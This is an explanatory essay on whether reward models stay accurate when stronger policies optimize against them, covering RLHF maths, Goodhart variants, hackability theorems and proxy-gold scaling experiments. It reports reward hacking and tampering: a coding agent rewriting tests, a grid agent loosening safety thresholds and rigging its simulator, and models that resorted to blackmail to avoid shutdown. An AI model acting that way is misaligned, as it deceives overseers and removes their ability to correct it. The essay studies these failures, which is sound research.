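# Do learned reward models stay accurate when much stronger policies are optimized against them?

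## What the assumption says and where it is used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and gives a numerical estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

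A reward model's score (the proxy reward) is only a substitute for the quality developers want (the true reward), so training helps as long as the two rise together. Several proposals for aligning very capable AI systems (making them act as people intend) assume that they will keep rising together when policies are much better at finding high-scoring answers. This assumption has different versions, some more plausible than others.

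### From comparisons to a score

Developers begin with a language model trained on a great deal of text, which can continue any passage. They fine-tune it on prompts paired with answers that people wrote, which teaches it to follow instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give two reasons to train it further. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness nobody can write down the one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

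Annotators read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Only the pattern across many other choices can show whether people were rewarding the correct name, the cautious tone or the greater length, because this one choice is consistent with all three.

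To build the reward model, developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons in which the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

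Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that annotators should prefer a 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%. Fitting minimizes the average, over all recorded choices, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

A reward model's loss on a pair is 0.13 if it scores the preferred answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and a single score has no meaning on its own. The loss also covers only answers that somebody compared, so the reward model's scores for other kinds of answers are extrapolations.

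Developers accept the extrapolation because it reduces the amount of human labelling they need. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that InstructGPT used about 50,000 human comparisons for about 300,000 training episodes. He added that at this scale people could have labelled every episode. He regards the saving as ordinary generalization because developers label a random sample of the tasks they train on.

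### Raising the score

In reinforcement learning the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as

maximize: average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. It is the average, over many answers drawn from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting one. It is measured in nats, and zero means no change. The weight τ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Developers include the penalty because a policy that drifts far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

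A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the policy as it is: sample n answers and keep the one that the grader scores highest. The kept answers still follow a different distribution from the starting policy's, and the distance has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation is short. Give each answer a rank u, the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. For a random answer u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n, plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. For n = 1,000 the result is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. An answer kept from a thousand is then typically some 370 times more probable under best-of-n than under the starting policy. Each further tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats, so a million samples reach 12.8. (The formula assumes that no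 two answers tie. A policy that always gives the same answer stays at zero however often one samples it, so with ties the formula is an upper bound.)

Two policies can be the same number of nats from the starting policy but have changed in very different ways. In the best-known experiments on the subject, reinforcement learning used roughly ten times as much KL as best-of-n, according to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF. We therefore can't infer a safe number of nats for one method from a safe number for the other.

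Nathan Lambert's lecture also distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization, which are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy earns more proxy reward, even on fresh prompts, while the true reward falls. Adding more prompts would not fix this by itself, because the proxy reward is a flawed measure of the true reward. Lambert says, "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

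His main example is an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything, including one user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. Benchmarks had looked good, and users in trial comparisons had preferred the new version. Only expert testers remarked that it felt off. The example is less clear-cut than a reward model diverging from its raters, because the raters' own clicks favored the wrong behavior.

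### Learned graders and coded tests

Besides reward models, developers also use AI judges and coded tests as graders. AI judges are language models prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers. Coded tests are programs that, for example, run software against known cases or compare a final number with the right one. Lambert sees today's version of overoptimization largely with coded tests, where models exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task.

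A reward model errs where it generalizes badly from the comparisons it was trained on, while a coded test, which has no learned parts, errs where its author forgot a case. In a few fields, coded tests hardly err at all. Leike gives the example of a proof checker, which accepts only proofs that follow from the stated axioms.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, an agent earns reward for behaviour that the reward function wrongly scores highly. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A coding agent that rewrites the test file is tampering. This exposes a problem with file permissions, but it gives very little evidence about whether a reward model trained on human preferences would have stayed accurate. Successful optimization against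 a proof checker is equally poor evidence that a reward model that grades essays would stay accurate.

### More pressure, or a more capable policy

People use "stronger optimization" to mean two different things. A developer can put more optimization pressure on a given policy, with more training steps, a lower KL penalty or a larger n in best-of-n sampling, or can start from a more capable policy. Leike and colleagues listed both the number of training steps and the capacity of the model among the factors that affect an agent's performance, and they saw it as an advantage of reward modelling that one can plug "a more capable agent" into the same setup.

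A reward model can hold up against a weak policy and fail against a stronger one at the same optimization pressure. Suppose it gives the highest score to a subtle kind of false proof that takes skill to write. A weak policy writes such a proof once in a million attempts, so best-of-1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A stronger policy writes one in every hundred attempts, so best-of-1,000 will almost certainly find one. The pressure is 5.9 nats in both cases. Experiments that raised the pressure on the weak policy to that level would have found no problem with the reward model.

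The difference can also work in the grader's favour. A stronger policy may write many more correct proofs, so that honest answers get the top scores and the flaw never matters. Leike and colleagues allowed for both outcomes, since higher performance makes surprising, unintended behaviour more likely but may also make an agent better at avoiding unsafe states. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Experiments can easily vary the pressure, but nobody can yet run them with policies far stronger than today's.

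### Three versions of the claim

The fixed-grader claim is that a reward model trained once stays accurate however strongly a policy optimizes against it. If this were true, aligning stronger models would take almost no extra work. Developers would collect preferences once, and every later gain in capability would make policies better at satisfying those preferences.

The limited-optimization claim is that a reward model stays accurate enough if optimization stops within a known limit, such as a set number of nats. That may be all a company needs to turn this year's model into a product. The claim gives less support to the argument about much stronger systems, because someone has to know the limit before training passes it, and the limit has to allow enough improvement to make the training worthwhile.

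The updated-grader claim is that a grader stays accurate if developers retrain, strengthen or assist it as the policy improves. The case for scaling present methods depends mostly on this claim. It includes the limited claim, because the grader is fixed between updates. Each stretch of training must end before the scores become inaccurate, and the next update must repair whatever went wrong. The collapse of a frozen reward model therefore refutes the fixed-grader claim but not the updated-grader claim, though it shows how soon an update would have been needed.

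### Who relies on which

None of the researchers discussed here defends the fixed-grader claim, not even those most hopeful about learned graders. Leike and colleagues come closest, with a short proof that if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, then some reward function has only well-behaved optimal policies. This function rewards the agent if and only if its history belongs to the acceptable set. But they then ask whether a reward model could represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data and generalize correctly. They report that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models, recommend fresh human feedback throughout training, and call reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

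Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. The user trains a first agent in the ordinary way, then uses it to help evaluate a second, which helps evaluate a third, and so on. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helpers would summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters, each of which is easier than writing the book. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the method can succeed only if the feedback keeps the reward model accurate in every situation that is familiar to the acting model. If the errors at each level stay small, trust in the first agent extends to the later ones, as in a proof by induction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the errors accumulate instead. They also warn that if the user omits some aspect of the task when dividing up the work, the next agent may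 change that aspect in any direction.

All this assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing it. Part of the support comes from complexity theory. With known algorithms, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time, while checking a proposed trip is quick. The analogy makes reward models look more reliable than they are, because they can't check an output exactly, as an algorithm can check a round trip.

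Leike's 2022 essay also offers evidence from ordinary life. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But if a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees deciding at random would already agree on 62.5%. Two committees can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that their decisions are accurate.

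Leike himself names exceptions. Writing one's signature is easier than verifying it, and adversarial inputs may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. For example, a reviewer will miss a backdoor planted by controlling the randomness of a model's training if they don't know that this is possible. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier presentation of his plan, argued that the adversarial case is the normal one. Selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer, so evaluation loses its advantage when somebody optimizes against it. Another participant replied that nobody knows how large this effect is for alignment research. Experiments can provide evidence on that question.

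Leike grants that no metric holds up under indefinite optimization, but says some are useful until a better one is needed. He asks only that recursive reward modelling last until it can supervise AI systems that do alignment research. This combines the limited and updated claims. The main danger he sees is that the policy's own progress may change the distribution of answers faster than developers update the reward model. A reader of the essay had a similar worry on a larger scale, that alignment work would always lag behind capabilities.

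*AI is easy to control* (2023), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, makes a broader case. It argues that developers control all of an AI's training data and decide exactly what reward each action gets, which is far more control than anyone has over another person, and that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. The last step is a short version of the updated-grader claim. The premise about reward supports it less than it seems to, because a developer can set a reward precisely but wrongly, and a reward taken from a reward model includes that model's errors. A later commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* repeated the generational argument, saying that nobody has models that are reliably smarter than people, but that there are "pretty smart and very aligned" ones, which can monitor their successors. Whether this works depends largely on how big the step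 between generations is.

By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His best evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) is that Anthropic fixed a fault in earlier models, which had been willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic added supervised examples, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate of what he calls agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero. This is what the updated-grader claim predicts, since the fault went away after developers changed the training signal. However, his best overall measure of alignment is itself a grader, in which an auditing agent tries to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the result. He calls this measure "very imperfect".

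He also limits the evidence to what he calls "easy mode", in which people can still read and understand what the models produce. Beyond that, he expects training to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team devoted much of its oversight research in 2025 to hard tasks without clear right answers, but had made little progress on them. He suggests that for parts of alignment research, people could write a rubric, optimize against it, and refine it, repeating the process until the rubric is hard enough to hack. A reader objected that the models doing the research and the models checking it would be closely related. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If the policy and its judge share a blind spot, they won't disagree, so people won't notice that the rubric needs more refining.

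## The theory of selecting on an imperfect score

Choosing the answers with the highest scores means choosing partly for quality and partly for errors in the scores. The proportions depend on the kind of error, and researchers have worked them out for several kinds. In the mildest case, more optimization always improves quality, though by less than it improves the scores, and in the worst case it leaves the policy worse than before training.

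### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects each of them to reward models.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the true reward plus noise. Annotators sometimes click the wrong button or rate an answer too generously, and the reward model learns some of these errors, so the answers with the highest scores tend to be both good and overrated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone.

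In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the true reward over the usual range but not outside it. Suppose the longer answer was the better one in every training comparison. The reward model then gives higher scores to longer answers at any length, even when the extra text is padding. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

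Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart. If informative answers are both longer and better, length predicts quality without causing it. A policy that adds words but no information then raises its score without improving quality. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, because the correlation in the data is real.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent works out how to fool the proxy and does so. If the proxy is a reward model, the agent would be a policy that can predict the reward model's mistakes and writes text to trigger them. Gao and colleagues thought their own models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured may break down once policies are capable enough. The other kinds of Goodhart don't require this ability, and can appear when someone takes the highest-scoring of a thousand samples from a policy that has never had contact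 with the reward model.

### Independent noise

The regressional case has a simple formula. Let X be an answer's true reward, Z the noise and P = X + Z the score, and suppose that X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Then

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

We can derive it by finding the number b that makes X − bP uncorrelated with P. Because the noise Z is independent of X, the covariance of X with P is Var(X), and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z). So b = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so X − bP is independent of the score P. Each extra point of score therefore adds b points to the expected true reward.

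With equal variances, b is one half, and an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the same answer is on average only 1 point better. But b is always above zero, so in this case the true reward rises as long as the proxy does. Gao and colleagues saw their stand-in for the true reward rise and then fall, so they concluded that this kind of noise couldn't be the whole explanation.

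A weaker result holds for independent noise of any shape. A good answer needs less luck than a bad one to pass a given score threshold, so the answers that pass are at least as good, on average, as answers in general. Selection may not raise the average true reward, but it can lower it only if the errors are related to the quality of the answers.

### Errors with heavy tails

If the errors are independent but heavy-tailed, the gain from selection falls to zero as selection gets stronger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the share of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are an example, since one day's change can exceed the net change over years. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors.

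To illustrate their construction, suppose that the share of answers with an error above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average score about 15 points higher than the starting policy's, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gives answers with errors above a million, just one in 100,000 of its answers has to be of this kind for the same 15-point gain, and the divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats. Raising the threshold further makes it possible to reach any average score at a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

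The trick fails if the share above t is e^(−t), which counts as light-tailed. Gaining 10 points the same way then takes about 10 nats, whether t is a thousand or a million.

Kwa and colleagues get a similar result without a KL penalty, by keeping only answers whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept answers returns to the average over all answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which law applies. The "catastrophic Goodhart" described by Kwa and colleagues is closer to the weak law,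 since the policy ends up no better or worse than it began.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring strings. The best string they found was very improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence against the extreme failure in these two models. However, the tests examined the scores rather than the errors in them, and the search covered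 a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings.

Light-tailed errors are enough for success only if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that in that case, if the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They think independence fails in practice, and they give an example where the gain is limited even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. The true reward in the example is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for answers within one point of the average and zero for all others. As the score threshold rises from 1 to 4, the average true reward of the answers above it falls from about 0.74 to about 0.32, because more of the high scores come from mediocre answers with lucky errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average for very high thresholds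 as 0. Working out the integral gives 1, the top of the noisy range, but the gain is limited either way. They suggest that some kind of dependence between error and quality also explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

### A rare answer that wins

The true reward can fall below its starting level only if some bad answers get especially inflated scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting policy gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and C the remaining 2%. The true chance that an answer is acceptable is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to this chance and 40% to a spurious feature, which has a value of 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C. The resulting scores are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C.

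The worst answer has the highest score by a small margin, but the starting policy rarely gives it. The correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88 over the starting policy's answers, so this reward model would look good on an ordinary accuracy test.

The policy that exactly maximizes average score minus τ times KL divergence multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. With Gans's numbers, this formula gives the following.

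| Penalty weight τ | Share of A / B / C | Average score | Average acceptability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% / 19% / 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 91% / 3% / 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 77% / 0% / 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31% / 0% / 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

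At first the policy mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is nearly gone, the policy can raise the score further only by replacing A with C. This raises the score by about 0.02 but cuts acceptability by more than half. A developer who watched only the score would see continuous but slowing progress.

This partly supports the limited-optimization claim, because a penalty weight of τ = 0.04 gives a clearly better policy than the one developers started with. But developers can't tell from the column of scores when to stop lowering τ. In Gans's example, C overtakes A when τ drops below about 0.0063, and making C 10,000 times rarer at the start would only lower that threshold to about 0.0016. That calculation assumes that training finds the exact optimum, but real training can't reinforce an answer that never comes up.

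### Conditions for a safe proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, looked for proxies that rule out such reversals altogether. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. One policy gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time, so its average true and proxy rewards are both 1.1. Another policy always gives the middle answer. Switching to it raises the average proxy reward to 1.5 and lowers the average true reward to 1.

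Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy has this problem. If all randomized policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Both average rewards are linear in the probabilities of the answers, so in every other case some small shift of probability raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. With a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies can exist. The theorem is a strong argument against hoping for a perfect guarantee. It is only a weak argument that training will go wrong, because training may never make the harmful shift that the theorem proves exists.

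In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy is then a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a wall, for example because the probability of some action has reached zero. The point then slides along the wall, and after enough turns it may be moving in a direction that lowers the true reward. If the developer knows that the true reward's direction is within 30 degrees of the proxy's, the true reward is certain to rise until the path has turned 60 degrees from the proxy's direction. Stopping there avoids any fall. But the developer needs information about the true reward to know the angle, and because the rule guards against the worst true reward within that angle, it often stops training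 while there are still gains to make. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments where they knew the true reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a quantity that is easier to estimate, the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. They speak of reward hacking when a proxy has a positive correlation of this kind and optimizing it still makes the true reward worse than the starting policy's. They prove that, with both gains in standard deviations,

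true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the policy has moved. For a single prompt, it equals the squared ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the starting policy's answers, minus one. The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. At a given χ², the worst policy is the one whose movement goes entirely into the remainder.

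In Gans's example ρ is 0.88. At a penalty weight of 0.04 the bound guarantees an acceptability of at least 0.83, and the actual value is 0.86. At 0.005 it guarantees only 0.54, and the actual value is 0.55. The bound is close in both cases, so a developer who knew ρ and the spread of the true reward could have used it as a warning. The example of heavy-tailed errors above shows why squaring helps. As the hack became rarer and more extreme, the policy's KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003, while χ² grew from about 100,000 to about 100 million. A χ² penalty would have stopped a policy that incurred almost no KL penalty. However, keeping χ² small limits useful change as well as harmful change. For a policy to give excellent answers that its starting version almost never gave, χ² has to be large, and then the bound guarantees nothing useful unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

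### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed objective must contain to be safe when much more capable agents optimize it. The objectives they study score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. They use two baselines, neither of which has any information about what the designer wants. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function rearranges the world into something arbitrary, which is much worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

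Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward, in bits, that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ D / attainability

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, of being one that a capable agent could bring about. Attainability is the highest such chance for any single outcome. D measures the gap between the threshold and what maximizing an arbitrary reward would achieve. If the threshold is 0.5 and maximizing an arbitrary reward achieves 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, D is 2.3 bits. If even the easiest outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The requirement is so large because the agent may be unable to reach any given good outcome, so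 the objective has to identify enough of them that one is likely to be within reach.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who noticed these tricks could forbid them, but the theorem concerns tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

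The theorem's relevance to reward models depends on its assumptions. One is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one outcome from another. Reward models are useful because they do generalize across outcomes, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and attainability is defined for groups. They argue that the number of bits required is still enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems too pessimistic for broad groups. If a group of good outcomes is so broad that the agent can nearly always reach some member of it, attainability is close to 1 and only a few bits are required. The same is true of a chatbot if the outcome is the text of its answer, since a policy can produce any text. The theorem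 is much more worrying for agents that act over long periods in a world their designers can't predict.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to do better but leave the conditions for future work, so the theorem applies only to the claim about fixed graders. They also prove a result that favours limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the equally promising untrained policies turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimization pressure that beats the harmless baseline. The proof doesn't identify the right pressure for a proxy that a developer already has.

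### Does training look for the grader's mistakes?

Most of these results describe a policy with the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, or with the highest possible score. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 to drawing conclusions about training from such policies. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he argued that developers don't need a grader that scores every conceivable input sensibly, because a well-aligned system wouldn't search for inputs that fool it.

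Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that the policy actually gave. If an answer has a probability of one in a trillion, a billion samples have about a 0.1% chance of including it, so even an absurdly high score for it will usually have no effect. In addition, a policy that got high scores for honest help may have learned to help honestly, without containing a copy of the grader or aiming to score well. Such a policy might not search for answers that fool the grader, just as a person who cares about their friends doesn't look for a situation that would trick them into thinking their friends are happy.

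This is a good objection to using the theory to predict the outcome of training, because training may never reach a reward model's terrible maxima. Kwa and colleagues similarly concede that the policies in their theorem, which have high scores and almost no KL divergence, are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the training dynamics determine which family training ends up in. Marklund and colleagues concede that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which isn't explicitly optimizing an objective. They add that some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were, and they call for work on when frozen systems are safe.

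A grader can fail long before a policy finds the outputs it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured a decline with both ordinary reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and nobody thinks those policies had found the highest-scoring text possible. In Gans's example, the harmful answer starts with a probability of 2%, so ordinary sampling can easily produce it.

Training also changes which answers the policy produces. A policy that starts with answers of 200 words may have almost no chance of writing one of 5,000. But if slightly longer answers score slightly better, training makes 250 words normal, then 300, and the policy can gradually reach answers that its starting version would almost never have produced. We therefore can't set a limit on what the trained policy will do by estimating what the starting policy would sample in a billion attempts. More capable policies make the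 problem worse if they start out closer to making the subtle mistakes that graders reward.

Some systems also search for high scores when they run. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring sample, and some agents generate many plans and carry out the one their grader scores highest. Turner's objection works best for systems that don't choose their behaviour this way, which is partly a design choice. The objection doesn't make the fixed-grader claim true, because that claim covers optimization of any strength, but it does show that the updated-grader claim can be true even if every successive grader would give its highest scores to terrible answers, as long as each one accurately scores the answers that come up before the next update.

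Theory can't determine which answers those will be. Each result above also depends on a number that developers don't know in advance, such as how heavy-tailed the errors are, how closely the proxy correlates with the true reward, or how often the policy gives a bad answer that scores well. Depending on these values, the true reward can keep rising or fall below its starting level, so the size of the problem has to be measured.

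## Experiments in which a second model stands in for true quality

Finding where the proxy diverges from the true reward requires measuring true quality repeatedly during optimization. Human ratings would be expensive because the effects are small and the curves need many points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that people can't supply timely numerical scores during a training run, and observes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization therefore used a synthetic set-up. In this set-up, a large reward model replaces the human raters. Its scores are defined as the true reward, and experimenters can query it as often as they like.

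### A gold model and its imitators

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold reward model. They had it score pairs of answers from the policy and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They set aside a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each stage they scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

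The proxy model is deliberately smaller than the gold model. In practice, developers train a large reward model to imitate human judgement, which is more complicated than the model can represent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training a small proxy to imitate a large gold model simulates this problem at a smaller scale.

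Gao and colleagues included the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among their prompts. When a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked the samples, the best of 10 was "A sponge", which is right. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. That is slightly above the sponge's 0.48, so the gold model is wrong about this riddle. The gold score fluctuates like this on a single prompt, and only the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

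### Two laws and their peaks

On average the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found a short formula for the gain in gold score under each method. Both formulas use the distance d = √KL:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. Their values depend on the method and the proxy, and experimenters have to estimate them from data. (The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold very close to the start. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra coefficient.)

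The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, or about the best of 150 samples. At that point the policy has gained one standard deviation of gold score. The gain falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000, 0.66 for the best of 60,000, and zero at 16 nats. Whatever the coefficients, the curve is fairly flat near the peak, so optimizing to twice the ideal KL loses only 17% of the best possible gain. Optimizing to four times the ideal KL loses all of it.

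Under reinforcement learning, the peak's position is much more sensitive. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats. But stopping at 20 nats when β is 0.5 would still preserve about four fifths of the maximum gain. If these laws hold, the limited-optimization claim doesn't require developers to know the limit precisely.

The best evidence for the first law is a successful prediction. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it extrapolated well when they then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Their test for reinforcement learning is weaker. They fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

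A developer making the same kind of forecast would need some measurements of true reward, since α and β describe the gold score. The proxy score can't replace these measurements, and Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for it, although it looked close to a straight line in d. The developer could collect human ratings at low KL and extrapolate, but early measurements constrain α much more than β, which determines when the decline begins.

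The two methods look more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score than on one of gold score against KL. Reinforcement learning at first needs a somewhat larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With larger proxies, the peak was higher and came later. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as proxies grew. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret its decline as a sign that larger proxies are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

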